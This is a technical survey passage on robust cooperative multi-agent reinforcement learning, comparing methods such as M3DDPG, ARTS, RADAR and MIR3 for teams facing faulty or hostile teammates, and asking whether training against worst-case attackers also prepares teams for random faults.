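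The attacker's learning speed matters because the attacker and the team train against each other. If the attacker learns slowly, the team learns to withstand only weak attacks, but an attacker that learns too fast can make every attempt fail, so that the team's reward no longer distinguishes better actions from worse ones.

### Attackers that are only locally the worst

Even with the team's policy fixed, step 3 may not find the most harmful attacker. Training changes the attack policy a little at a time and can stop where no small change does more harm. For instance, a hostile robot may learn to stand still, which lowers the team's score by 5 points. Blocking the exit would lower it by 12, but the robot would have to cross the room first. A robot that has learned only half of the route does less harm than one that stands still, so training pushes the policy back to standing still.

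If training finds the attack policy $\hat\sigma$, then

$$J(\pi,\hat\sigma)\;\ge\;\min_{\sigma}J(\pi,\sigma)$$

so the team's measured return is an upper bound on its true worst case. Training several attackers from different starting points can lower the bound, but does not show that a worse attacker is impossible.

### M3DDPG

An early method avoided training attackers altogether. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, extended MADDPG so that each agent learns as if all the others were acting to harm it. In M3DDPG, agent $i$ solves

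$$\max_{\mu_i}\;\min_{a_j,\;j\ne i}\;Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N),\qquad a_i=\mu_i(o_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is its policy, $o_i$ its observation, $x$ everyone's observations together, and $Q_i$ its critic's estimate of the return. An exact search for the most harmful actions would be too slow, since the actions are continuous and the critic is a neural network. M3DDPG instead takes one step in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate fastest:

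$$\hat a_j=a_j-\alpha\,\nabla_{a_j}Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N)\qquad\text{for every } j\ne i$$

The algorithm includes these altered actions in the critic's learning target for the next step, so the critic learns a value that accounts for harm at every later step too. It then trains the actor to choose the action that works best when the other agents act in this altered way. This adds one gradient computation per update.

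The step size $\alpha$ sets how hostile the imagined teammates are. At $\alpha=0$ the method is ordinary MADDPG. A small step keeps the imagined actions close to the teammates' actual ones, so the agent prepares for only mild harm. With a large step, the gradient no longer predicts the critic's output at the altered actions, and agents may fail to learn. Li and colleagues chose among 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and scaled the gradient to a fixed length because unscaled steps made learning unstable.

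A single gradient step can also move away from the worst action. Suppose a teammate is steering straight ahead and the critic's estimate is 10. Steering slightly left lowers the estimate to 8, and steering slightly right raises it, but a hard right turn causes a collision and lowers it to 2. The step goes left, so the agent never prepares for the collision. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their agents explore only the locally worst situation. *ROMAX* (2021) adds that the step gives only an upper bound on the inner minimum.

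Another limitation is that harmful actions are used only in the updates. During episodes, all agents follow their actual policies with some exploration noise. The critic's training data therefore contain little or no serious sabotage, so its estimates for such behaviour are probably unreliable.

The experiments used four particle-world games in which a team faces an opponent. In one, two agents cover two landmarks so that the opponent can't tell which is the target; in another, three slow predators chase a fast prey. For the hardest test, Li and colleagues froze each team and trained a new opponent from scratch on the negative of the team's reward. The M3DDPG teams earned more than the MADDPG teams in all four games. However, the only hostile agents were outside opponents, and no teammate broke down. Later researchers still often used M3DDPG as a defence against hostile or failing teammates.

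### Teams with antagonists

In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) trained attackers using a scheme called ARTS. Every agent has two policies, a protagonist policy for the cooperative task and an antagonist policy that learns from the negative of the protagonists' reward. Before each episode, a random draw decides which agents use their antagonist policies. The share of antagonists, called the antagonist ratio, stays fixed throughout training. After each episode, the algorithm updates both the protagonist and antagonist policies.

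Sharing policies in this way keeps the number of attackers manageable. With eight agents and four antagonists, one agent could face 35 different groups of antagonists among its seven teammates. Instead of preparing the agent for each group separately, ARTS trains 16 policies in total. Only the antagonists can tell who is on which side.

The test task is a simulated factory with a five-by-five grid of machines. Each of the four or eight agents must complete four processing tasks at the right machines and then leave by the exit, all within 50 steps. Agents travel on narrow conveyor belts and can share a position only at certain hubs, so one agent can easily block another. The score is the completion rate, the share of protagonists that finish.

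Teams trained without antagonists never had a completion rate above 50% when antagonists made up at least three quarters of the team. Teams trained with three quarters antagonists did much better in those tests. With eight agents, the independently learning version still had a completion rate above 60% when at least half of the team were antagonists. But both this version and the QMIX version had lower completion rates when their partners were cooperatively trained agents from other runs.

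Phan and colleagues also tried the extreme case of one protagonist against all the other agents. Two versions of this training improved slightly faster than the other methods for the first 1,000 episodes but got markedly worse after 3,000. Their protagonists did poorly in every test, although one version produced some of the most effective attackers.

### RADAR

A fixed antagonist ratio has to suit the task, but the designer seldom knows in advance how many agents will fail. In *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) therefore drew a new ratio between 0 and 1 for every phase of ten episodes and changed which agents were antagonists from episode to episode. They updated the protagonists in odd phases and the antagonists in even phases, keeping the other side fixed.

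The varying number of antagonists creates a technical problem, because a central network such as QMIX's mixing network expects a fixed number of inputs. The new method, RADAR, uses a simpler scheme called value decomposition, in which the team's value is the sum of its members' values. A sum can have any number of terms. RADAR learns one sum for each side:

$$\sum_{i\in D_{\text{pro}}}Q_i^{\text{pro}}(\tau_i,a_i)\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{|D_{\text{pro}}|}{N}\,G\Big],\qquad \sum_{j\in D_{\text{ant}}}Q_j^{\text{ant}}(\tau_j,a_j)\approx-\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{|D_{\text{pro}}|}{N}\,G\Big]$$

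$D_{\text{pro}}$ and $D_{\text{ant}}$ are the protagonists and antagonists in the episode, $\tau_i$ is agent $i$'s history, $N$ is the number of agents, and $G$ is the protagonists' return. Each agent gets its own value, which helps it learn how its actions contributed to the result. Phan and colleagues included the factor $|D_{\text{pro}}|/N$ to stop episodes with few antagonists from dominating the learning, because returns are large in those episodes. As printed, though, the factor shrinks the returns of small protagonist teams, and those returns are usually small already, so it seems to work against this aim.

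The number of antagonists is the ratio times $N$, rounded up. Taken literally, this rule means that a fully healthy team almost never appears in training, and that with four agents, about a quarter of the phases have no protagonists. If the experiments used this rule, RADAR's teams learned to cooperate with almost no practice as a complete team.

Phan and colleagues tested RADAR in factories with 4 and 16 agents and in two predator-prey games. One game had four predators and two prey on a seven-by-seven grid, and the other had eight predators and four prey on a ten-by-ten grid. To catch a prey, a predator must reach the prey's position while another predator is in sight. They trained each method 20 times, for 40,000 episodes each time.

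Before these runs, the researchers prepared 40 groups of test agents. Ten groups had trained cooperatively. The other thirty were antagonists from training at ratios of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, ten from each ratio. During training, the researchers regularly replaced part of the team with each test group and played 50 episodes. They reported the average score with the cooperative groups and the lowest score with any group, both adjusted for the number of protagonists.

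| Task | Average with cooperative test agents | Lowest score with any test group |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 4 predators | RADAR slightly behind ordinary cooperative methods | RADAR and ordinary methods similar |
| Predator-prey, 8 predators | RADAR slightly behind | RADAR clearly best |
| Factory, 4 agents | RADAR slightly behind | RADAR clearly best |
| Factory, 16 agents | RADAR best | RADAR clearly best |

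M3DDPG came last on both measures in all four tasks. The ordinary methods' lowest scores were especially poor in the large factory, even though a larger team has more members who could compensate for a failure.

Varying the ratio removed the need to tune it, though it did not beat every fixed ratio. On average, training with no antagonists worked better than training with half antagonists in the small factory but worse in the large one. RADAR ranked first or second in both. A version with a single protagonist improved fastest at first and then declined, because the antagonists learned to stall the one agent still trying to work. The same decline had appeared in the 2020 experiments. This suggests that training an agent to assume everyone else is hostile fails even when the attackers are real, at least in tasks that one agent can hardly do alone.

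### Motivated by breakdowns, trained against enemies

RADAR's stated purpose is to cope with agents whose behaviour changes because of software updates or hardware or software failures. The ARTS paper gives similar reasons and adds malicious attacks. Yet both methods train with antagonists that learn to do as much harm as they can, and Phan and colleagues treat these as representing failures in general.

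| Replacement teammates | ARTS (2020) | RADAR (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy agents from another training run | Half the team | Half the team |
| Agents acting at random | Half the team | Not tested |
| Trained antagonists | From a quarter of the team to all but one member | A quarter, half or three quarters of the team |
| Crashed or frozen agents | Not tested | Not tested |

The healthy replacements represent a software update reasonably well. Only the random agents in the 2020 tests resemble a breakdown, and neither study included a machine that simply stops. RADAR's worst-case score is the minimum over all test groups. That minimum probably comes from an antagonist group in most cases, so the score is a poor measure of how agents handle milder failures.

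In ARTS's comparison of attackers, random agents did the least damage of the replacements. The eight-agent factory was the only setting where they stopped more than half of the protagonists from finishing. The most effective trained antagonists stopped 67% with four agents and 71% with eight. Phan and colleagues conclude that trained antagonists find weaknesses more reliably than random ones. But random agents made up half the team and trained antagonists three quarters or more, so some of the difference comes from the number of agents replaced. The averages also include protagonists that could barely do the task whatever their teammates did.

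The right response to a broken partner can differ from the right response to a hostile one. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) make this point in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* about agents that must work with strangers, comparing adversaries with low-skilled partners. In RADAR's predator-prey game, for example, a predator that wanders at random is still useful because a capture only requires a second predator in sight. A hostile predator can learn to stay out of sight. A team that has learned to expect hostility may therefore give up captures that a broken partner would have made possible.

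### What the teams learn to do differently

In the ARTS factory, antagonists approached the protagonists to block their paths, and the protagonists learned to keep away from every other agent. Phan and colleagues describe this behaviour as somewhat conservative and attribute it to the protagonists' inability to tell friend from enemy. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the protagonists that information. Keeping away from everyone makes the protagonists less reliant on any one member, but it may also explain the lower completion rates with cooperative strangers. The RADAR results are mostly scores, which don't show how its teams changed their behaviour.

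*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* presents StarCraft replays in which four Marines, one of them hostile, fought three enemy Marines. In an ordinary MADDPG team, the hostile Marine drew the others forward, and they died without attacking. Teams trained with M3DDPG and similar methods were rarely misled in this way, but they no longer concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time, and they also lost. Concentrated fire works only if teammates join in, so a team that expects betrayal may have good reason to abandon it, although the replays don't show why the tactic was missing.

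The benefit also depended on the underlying algorithm. In teams based on QMIX, the hostile member often misled its teammates even after robust training, and they moved at random without attacking. The paper suggests that this happens because QMIX's mixing network is built on the assumption that every agent contributes positively to the team.

### Later criticism

Researchers soon questioned M3DDPG's central assumption. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) found it too pessimistic for cooperative tasks and for tasks that mix cooperation with competition. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) describes M3DDPG's improvements as limited to adversarial tasks. Others object that M3DDPG is not robust enough. Both criticisms can be true, because M3DDPG assumes too many teammates are hostile and its small gradient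 step underestimates the harm each can do. *SAJA* (2025) still used it as a baseline defence, with one step of size 0.001 applied to all agents' actions together.

ARTS and RADAR use real attackers, but must spread their training over many combinations of them. A team of 16 has 65,534 possible groups of antagonists that leave at least one protagonist, more than RADAR's 40,000 training episodes. Networks can generalise between similar groups, but each attacker gets little practice with any one set of partners. The 2023 paper argues that attackers in ARTS and related methods have too many situations to explore, so they stay weak and the team learns to withstand only weak attackers. Its experiments tested this on another method that trains for each possible attacker. The team coped with the disturbances it had met in training, but a new attacker trained against the finished team could easily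 defeat it.

The paper's own method, MIR3, trains without any attackers. It subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$r_t-\lambda\,I(h_t;a_t)$$

The mutual information $I(h_t;a_t)$ measures how much the agents' actions depend on what they have observed and done so far. The penalty discourages agents from reacting strongly to everything their teammates do. If $\lambda$ is too large, the agents stop using their observations and the team fails even without an attacker. MIR3 withstood newly trained attackers better than M3DDPG and the other robust methods on six StarCraft tasks. Each team had extra units in these tests because a single hostile member otherwise made the battles unwinnable. On ten small physical robots that had to gather in one place, MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than the next best method's. Ordinary MADDPG failed completely on this task. The adversarially trained teams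 did much better, but the hostile robots still led one or several of those teams' members astray.

The comparison did not include RADAR. The paper also acknowledges that max-min training may work better when only a few kinds of attack are possible, because the attackers can then explore each one thoroughly. Later methods that still train with an attacker limit it with an attack budget, have the team estimate who is hostile, or use attackers at different levels of strength.

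## Does preparing for the worst cover every lesser failure?

ARTS and RADAR prepare a team for breakdowns by training it against enemies. Written out in full, the reasoning behind this has four steps.

1. A random fault is one of the behaviours that a Byzantine agent could show.
2. A max-min policy guarantees a minimum return against all of those behaviours.
3. Adversarial training finds that policy.
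4. The guaranteed minimum is good enough against mild faults.

If all four claims were true, a team that had trained against hostile teammates would not need to practice with broken ones. The first two are true by definition. The third can be false, and the fourth is wrong because guaranteeing a minimum is not the same as responding in the best way to a mild fault.

### What holds by definition

A Byzantine agent may take any action, including whatever a broken machine would do. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the term to cover both random actions caused by hardware or software errors and the actions of an agent under an adversary's control. Brief faults count too, since an attacker can follow the trained policy for most of an episode and depart from it for a single step.

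The guarantee follows from what a minimum is. For every fault $f$ that a permitted attacker could imitate,

$$J(\pi,f)\;\ge\;\min_{\sigma}J(\pi,\sigma)$$

and a max-min policy makes the right-hand side as large as possible. The average return over any mixture of such faults is also at least this large, because an average can't be lower than its smallest term.

However, $J$ is an average over episodes, so a single episode can still end below the minimum. The inequality also covers only the failures the designer allowed for. Li, Guo and colleagues let the attacker control one agent per episode, so a guarantee for their setting does not cover two robots that break down together. M3DDPG's imagined teammates deviate only slightly from their actual behaviour, which excludes a motor that jams at full power. Anyone claiming worst-case protection therefore needs to specify how many team members may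 fail and what they may do.

The guaranteed minimum also depends on what the attacker knows. In the corridor example from the previous section, a robot that picks a corridor at random is guaranteed an average return of 1/2 if the attacker parks without seeing which way the robot is heading. If the attacker can see this, it always blocks the robot's corridor and the guarantee drops to 0. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* proves a general version of this result. The best policy may have to be random when the attacker can't see the team's planned action, but when it can, the team loses nothing by using a policy that fixes one action for each situation and step.

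The best guaranteed return in the corridor task is 0. Every policy achieves this and is therefore max-min, so the worst-case objective gives no reason to prefer one to another. But if the teammate is broken rather than malicious, and stops in the left-hand corridor four times out of five, a robot that goes right earns 0.8 on average and one that goes left earns 0.2.

### Whether training finds the max-min policy

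As the previous section described, adversarial training can keep cycling or stop at an attacker that is only locally the worst, and theory offers limited guarantees against this. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their own algorithm converges if the attacker learns much faster than the team, because the attacker then stays close to its best response while the team's policy hardly changes. They say it is still an open problem to prove a guarantee that holds after a finite amount of training, ensures the global solution and needs no restrictive assumptions.

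This gap matters for accidents as well as for attacks. The hostile robot in the earlier example learned to stand still and never discovered that blocking the exit would do more harm, so a team that trained against it has had no practice with a blocked exit. A robot with a steering fault might roll into the exit by chance and stop there, which would do more harm than any attack the team met in training. A true max-min policy would have covered this accident, because an attacker could also block the exit.

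Harmless faults may cause trouble too. A trained attacker does whatever hurts the team, so during training the team rarely sees a partner doing something pointless, such as turning in circles in an empty corner. Neural networks are often unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, so the healthy agents might respond badly to this behavior even though it should not matter. A true max-min policy would handle this case, since an attacker could turn in circles deliberately if that confused the team, but a policy that only approximates max-min may not.

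### A guarantee is not a best response

Even a perfect max-min policy can be a poor choice when a teammate is broken rather than malicious. In the following invented example, an agent can rely on its one partner, work alone, or guard against the partner. The table gives each option's payoffs, its lowest payoff, and its largest regret, where regret is the gap between the option's payoff and the best payoff available with the same partner.

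| | Healthy partner | Randomly faulty partner | Hostile partner | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the partner | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 13 |
| Work alone | 6 | 5 | −2 | −2 | 5 |
| Guard | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Random-fault training never includes a hostile partner. If the partner is faulty in a share $q$ of training episodes, relying on it earns $10(1-q)$ on average and working alone earns $6(1-q)+5q=6-q$. Working alone is better only when $q$ is above 4/9, so a team trained with fewer faults than that learns to rely on the partner and gets −10 if the partner turns hostile.

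Adversarial training for the worst case leads to guarding, because guarding earns 3 against a hostile partner and no other option or random mixture of options earns as much. Guarding also earns 3 with a faulty partner, so the second step of the argument holds. But working alone would earn 5 with a faulty partner, 2 more than guarding, and with a healthy partner guarding earns 7 less than the best option.

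Guarding can have the highest average payoff only if more than 2/7 of all partners are hostile. If a share $h$ of episodes has a hostile partner and a share $q$ has a faulty one, working alone earns $6-q-8h$ on average. This is below 3 only when $8h+q$ is above 3. Since $q$ can be at most $1-h$, $h$ must be above 2/7. With no faulty partners, the threshold is 3/8.

Including performance in normal operation in the objective may not change the choice. The milder objective from the previous section adds the return without an attacker to the return under attack. Under this objective, relying scores 0, working alone 4 and guarding 6. Guarding still scores highest because the objective weights attacks and normal operation equally, however rare attacks are.

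Aggarwal and How (2026) discuss the same difficulty in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, using a game of capture the flag where the defenders know which of several places holds the flag but the attackers don't. They argue that a worst-case strategy can be too conservative because it concentrates on the most difficult possibility regardless of how likely it is. Li, Guo and colleagues make a similar objection to M3DDPG and related methods, which prepare each agent for a team made up entirely of enemies even though an adversary is unlikely to control everyone.

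Relying on probabilities is also risky, because an enemy may choose how often to appear. In one of Aggarwal and How's examples, the attacking team believes that three flag positions have probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, but the defenders change them to 0, 0.05 and 0.95. A strategy that suited the first set can do badly under the second. Aggarwal and How propose minimising the largest regret, while ignoring possibilities that are rare and can be expected to stay rare.

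In the payoff example, minimising the largest regret favours working alone, whether or not the designer ignores hostile partners as too rare. (If the agent may randomise over all three options, it minimises its largest regret by working alone seven times out of eight and guarding otherwise.) Working alone does much better than guarding with a healthy or faulty partner, but it gets −2 with a hostile one. If a negative payoff stands for a destroyed robot, the designer may still prefer to guard. Whether a guaranteed minimum is "good enough" depends on how much loss the designer will accept, which can't be determined mathematically.

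In some tasks, the same response suits both a broken teammate and a malicious one, so preparing for the worst doesn't hurt performance when the fault is mild. In the StarCraft experiment of Lin and colleagues, most of the harm came from being one unit short. A team that can fight with four units needs much the same tactics whether the fifth has crashed or is hiding on purpose. Preparing for the worst conflicts with handling milder failures in tasks where a broken teammate is still useful, or at least harmless, but a malicious one is dangerous.

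### The value of recognising a partner

An agent that knew its partner's type would rely on a healthy partner and earn 10, work alone beside a faulty one and earn 5, and guard against a hostile one and earn 3. It would still be guaranteed at least 3, the same as if it always guarded, but it would earn 7 more with a healthy partner and 2 more with a faulty one.

Suppose 90% of partners are healthy, 8% are faulty and 2% are hostile. An agent that recognises its partner's type earns 9.46 on average, compared with 8.80 for one that always relies on its partner, 5.76 for one that always works alone and 3 for one that always guards. Most of the gain over always guarding comes from the healthy partners, so when failures are rare, recognition helps a cautious team mainly by showing it when its partners are healthy.

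Li, Guo and colleagues give each agent a second network that uses the agent's own history to estimate which teammates are hostile. The agent's policy takes this estimate as an input. During training, the network learns from the correct answers, which are unavailable in deployment.

They tested the method in a small matrix game, in foraging and on a StarCraft map where four Marines, one of them hostile, face three enemy Marines. They also trained a version without the estimates and an ideal version that was told the true types. Against newly trained adversaries, the method performed about as well as the ideal version in all three environments. The version without the estimates did worse. In a StarCraft replay, its healthy Marines spread their fire over two enemies, and when the hostile Marine moved forward, two of them seemed to mistake this for help and retreated. This left a badly damaged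 teammate exposed, and it died at once. With the estimates, the healthy Marines concentrated their fire and took turns drawing the enemy. Because the estimates were the difference between the two versions, this is fairly direct evidence that recognition helps, although a replay shows only one game.

The method distinguishes only two types of partner, cooperative and hostile. A partner that acts at random is neither, so the network has to treat it as one or the other, or assign some probability to each. In the payoff example, an agent that mistakes a faulty partner for a hostile one guards against it and loses 2, while an agent that mistakes it for a healthy one relies on it and loses 5. Li, Guo and colleagues report good results from tests with randomly acting partners, but a team that should respond differently to faults and attacks probably needs a third type. The researchers mention richer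 sets of types as an extension.

An agent can also find the right response to a partner by trial, without identifying the partner's type. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) studies whether an agent can do better against weaker attacks while staying robust to the strongest. Its method trains a small set of policies for a single agent under attack, and the agent adapts among them once it is in use. The method discards a policy if another does at least as well against every attacker and better against some. By this test, an agent in the payoff example should keep all three options, because each is the best response to one kind of partner.

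### Why recognition takes time

A healthy partner sometimes does something unexpected, and a faulty one sometimes does the right thing by chance. Suppose one partner in a hundred is faulty, none is hostile, and a healthy partner takes the expected action 90% of the time. A faulty partner picks among five actions at random, so it takes the expected one only 20% of the time. A faulty partner is then eight times as likely as a healthy one to take an unexpected action.

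The odds of a fault start at 1 to 99, and by Bayes' rule each unexpected action multiplies them by eight. After two unexpected actions in a row, the probability of a fault is 39%, below the 44% (4/9) threshold above which working alone is better than relying on the partner. After three it is 84%, and the agent should switch to working alone. A faulty partner has only a 51% chance of taking three unexpected actions in its first three steps, and each expected action lowers the odds again, so the agent will often take longer to recognize a fault.

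Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, a policy that uses beliefs about its teammates does at least as well against the worst attacker as one that uses only the initial probabilities. In the proof, the beliefs converge to the teammates' true types, which can only happen if the types behave differently. The proof sets no limit on how long this takes or how much the team loses in the meantime.

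An agent could guard until it identifies its partner, then switch to the best action for that partner. Suppose the payoffs in the example build up evenly over ten steps and the agent can identify its partner after two. It then earns 8.6 with a healthy partner, 4.6 with a faulty one and 3 with a hostile one. It is still guaranteed at least 3, as long as it identifies its partner correctly.

A hostile partner may pretend to be healthy, which a faulty partner does not do. Fujimoto and colleagues note that an adversary may secretly control one of an agent's partners. If a hostile partner behaves well for two steps and then attacks, an agent that no longer revises its judgment of the partner keeps relying on it and ends with −7.4. An agent that returns to guarding after the first bad step ends with 1.7, which is still less than the guaranteed 3.

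An attacker that behaves well to disguise itself helps the agent in the meantime. Each step in which the agent relies on it and it behaves well earns the agent 0.7 more than guarding would, while the step of betrayal earns 1.3 less. If the attacker waits for two such good steps before betraying the agent, the agent ends with 3.1, slightly more than it would get from constant guarding. These earlier gains protect the agent only if it notices harm quickly and can recover from it, so they don't make up for a betrayal that destroys the team.

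### Learning under a hidden attack

Theorists have also studied teams that learn during deployment while some members are hostile. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (August 2026) considers a central controller that plans an action for every agent. An unknown but fixed group of agents can see the plan and replace their own actions. The controller observes the state and the reward, but not the actions the agents actually took.

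The paper gives no bound on how long it takes to find out who is hostile. Its learning method never identifies the hostile agents at all. The bound concerns security regret, the shortfall between the best achievable worst-case return and the worst-case return of the policies the team used. Over $K$ episodes,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{security regret}\big]\;\le\;\tilde{O}\big(H^2S\sqrt{AK}\big)+\mathbb{E}[D_K]$$

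where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. The notation $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. $D_K$ is the response gap, which adds up how much better the team did against the actual attacks than it would have done against the worst possible ones.

If the attacker always does its worst, $D_K$ is zero. The bound on the average shortfall per episode then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the team needs about four times as many episodes to halve the bound. If the attacker holds back, $D_K$ grows because the team does not learn from the attacker's behaviour what it needs to guard against.

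The first section described the proof that this is unavoidable. While a hostile partner refrains from attacking, both of the agent's actions earn the full reward, so the agent cannot learn which one protects the team, even if it knows the partner is hostile. Recognising a teammate's type therefore helps only if the team also knows how to respond to that type.

For a randomly faulty partner, the bound has the same weakness as the fourth step of the argument, because it compares the team's results with the worst-case value. In the payoff example, it would guarantee only that a team with a faulty partner approaches an average of at least 3, not the 5 that working alone earns.

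The bound is also far from practical. For a tiny task with two agents, two actions each, ten states and ten steps, the bound with its constants included takes more than 80 billion episodes to improve on the trivial limit, which assumes the largest possible loss in every episode. The method may learn much faster than its bound, but it depends on a planning step for which the paper gives no efficient algorithm.

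### Would enough random faults include the attacks?

One can also argue the reverse, that a team that trains with enough random faults will have met every attack, because an agent that acts at random will eventually do everything an attacker could do.

The premise is correct, but a random agent can take a very long time to produce a particular attack. Suppose an attack needs five particular actions in a row and the agent has ten choices at each step. A random agent produces the sequence with probability $10^{-5}$, or about once in 100,000 tries. RADAR's training lasted 40,000 episodes. With one try per episode, the attack would have about a 33% chance of appearing at least once in a training run of that length. If only a tenth of the episodes included a faulty agent, the chance would be about 4%. Even if the attack did appear, a single example among so many episodes would hardly change the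 team's policy.

These figures depend on how exact the attack has to be. If two of the ten actions would work at each step, a random agent succeeds once in 3,125 tries. If the attack is one particular action repeated five times, an actuator that jams on a randomly chosen action carries it out one time in ten, but a jammed actuator never produces a sequence of different actions. The team may also learn from part of an attack. A random agent produces the first two actions of an exact sequence once in 100 tries, and a team that has learned to react to them might stop the attack before it is complete. That won't help if those two actions look normal and do no harm by themselves.

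The reverse argument is much stronger in other tasks, where a single wrong action is ruinous. If one of the ten available actions always causes a disaster, an agent acting at random will almost certainly cause one within 60 steps, so a team trained with that agent gets plenty of practice with disasters. Level-Based Foraging seems to be at the other extreme. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in which most of the existing methods kept fairly high success rates there under random attacks, while an attack designed to disrupt coordination did much more damage.

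A short calculation covers both kinds of task. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a random partner happens to carry out the attack, $\bar J$ the team's average return with random partners, and $J_{\max}$ the highest possible return. The return under the attack, $J_{\text{attack}}$, then satisfies

$$J_{\text{attack}}\;\ge\;J_{\max}-\frac{J_{\max}-\bar J}{\varepsilon}$$

because the average could not be so high if the attack did more harm than this. Suppose the highest return is 10 and the average is 9.99. For an attack that a random partner carries out one time in ten, the team is sure of at least 9.9. For one that occurs once in 100,000 tries, the formula gives −990, which is no protection in a task where the lowest possible return is −10.

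Longer training makes the team more likely to meet a rare attack, but does not give the attack more weight in the average score. Suppose the team loses 20 points to the five-step attack, and a precaution that prevents it lowers the score by 0.01 points in every episode. With random partners, the team loses only 0.0002 points per episode to the attack on average, so a team that maximises its average score skips the precaution, even with unlimited training. To change that choice, the designer has to give harmful sequences more weight than chance does, which requires a way to find them.

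## Teams trained on one kind of failure and tested on the other

The most direct way to test transfer is to train one team with random faults and another against attackers, then test both on both kinds of failure. The comparison also requires a team trained without failures, because a team may win more games under attack simply by being better at the game overall.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in StarCraft in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The paper mainly presents a new attack and a defence against it, but one of its baselines is a team trained with random disturbances. Two other papers cover cases this comparison leaves out. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests teams with disabled members, and Li, Guo and colleagues trained new attackers against each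 finished team.

### The teams and the attackers

Lee and colleagues used six SMAC maps, on which 3 to 10 agents fight an equal number of enemies. They trained QMIX teams for one million steps without disturbances, then for three million more under one kind of disturbance, with five runs for each combination. They repeated the comparison with two related algorithms. VDN adds up the members' values, as RADAR does, and QPLEX combines them more flexibly.

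In the tests, every attacker on a given map had the same budget, either four or eight steps per game. (The paper gives conflicting budgets for two of the three-agent maps.) The random attacker chooses the steps, agents and actions at random.

The first learned attack comes from ROMANCE, a training method that Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*. A ROMANCE attacker chooses a moment and a victim, and the victim then takes the action that its own network rates lowest:

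$$\tilde a_t^i=\arg\min_{a}\,Q^i(\tau_t^i,a)$$

Here $\tau_t^i$ is the victim's history and $Q^i$ is its network's estimate of each action's value. Each override uses one unit of the budget. Because a team that trains against a single attacker may adapt only to that attacker, ROMANCE keeps a population of attackers. It favours those that do a lot of harm and behave differently from one another, and it replaces weak or redundant ones throughout the team's training.

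The second learned attack, Wolfpack, first takes over one randomly chosen agent for a step. For the next three steps, it takes over the teammates whose value estimates shift most in response to the first takeover, since they are the most likely to help that agent. A model that predicts the damage determines when the attack begins. The corresponding defence, WALL, is ordinary training with the Wolfpack attack switched on.

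Lee and colleagues also included two older schemes. RARL trains the team against one learned attacker, and RAP draws an attacker at random from a population.

### The grid

The rows show how the team trained, and the columns show what it faced in the test. Each cell gives the percentage of games won by QMIX, VDN and QPLEX, in that order, averaged over the six maps.

| Training | No attack | Random attack | ROMANCE attackers | Wolfpack attack |
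|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 98.7, 95.6, 98.4 | 78.6, 77.8, 62.3 | 69.6, 73.8, 57.2 | 39.4, 44.1, 33.1 |
| Random attack | 99.3, 98.9, 98.7 | 89.4, 91.8, 87.8 | 76.9, 78.3, 77.4 | 63.5, 61.5, 53.2 |
| One learned attacker (RARL) | 92.5, 94.7, 94.0 | 78.0, 80.7, 79.1 | 77.9, 77.9, 76.7 | 52.5, 49.4, 51.3 |
| Population of attackers (RAP) | 94.7, 97.1, 97.0 | 86.0, 88.7, 86.2 | 81.5, 89.3, 87.6 | 58.5, 65.0, 61.4 |
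| Evolving population (ROMANCE) | 97.0, 96.6, 97.1 | 87.8, 85.3, 81.1 | 87.5, 90.3, 86.4 | 59.1, 57.9, 57.3 |
| Wolfpack attack (WALL) | 99.4, 99.2, 99.2 | 95.9, 94.6, 95.3 | 93.6, 94.1, 93.2 | 93.4, 91.0, 92.6 |

The paper's printed QPLEX averages for RAP and ROMANCE do not match its results for the six maps, so the grid shows averages recalculated from those results. The largest correction raises ROMANCE's average win rate under the Wolfpack attack from 50.8% to 57.3%.

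The grid is incomplete. Lee and colleagues did not train or test any team with members that freeze or disappear. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests teams with such members but does not train any with them. The grid also has no column for an attacker trained from scratch against the finished team. Li, Guo and colleagues ran that test on teams that had trained with hostile members, but not on any team that had trained with random faults. So none of the three papers shows how well a team trained with random faults withstands an attacker that has learned that team's weaknesses.

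A simple ratio measures how much of the protection transfers:

$$T=\frac{W_{\text{other}}-W_{\text{none}}}{W_{\text{same}}-W_{\text{none}}}$$

$W_{\text{same}}$ is the win rate of the team trained on the kind of failure in the test, $W_{\text{other}}$ is the win rate of the team trained on the other kind, and $W_{\text{none}}$ is the win rate of the ordinary team. $T=1$ means that training on the other kind of failure helped as much as training on the kind in the test, and $T=0$ means that it did not help at all. The next table gives $T$ for random training and ROMANCE.

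| | QMIX | VDN | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on random attacks, tested against ROMANCE attackers | 41% | 27% | 69% |
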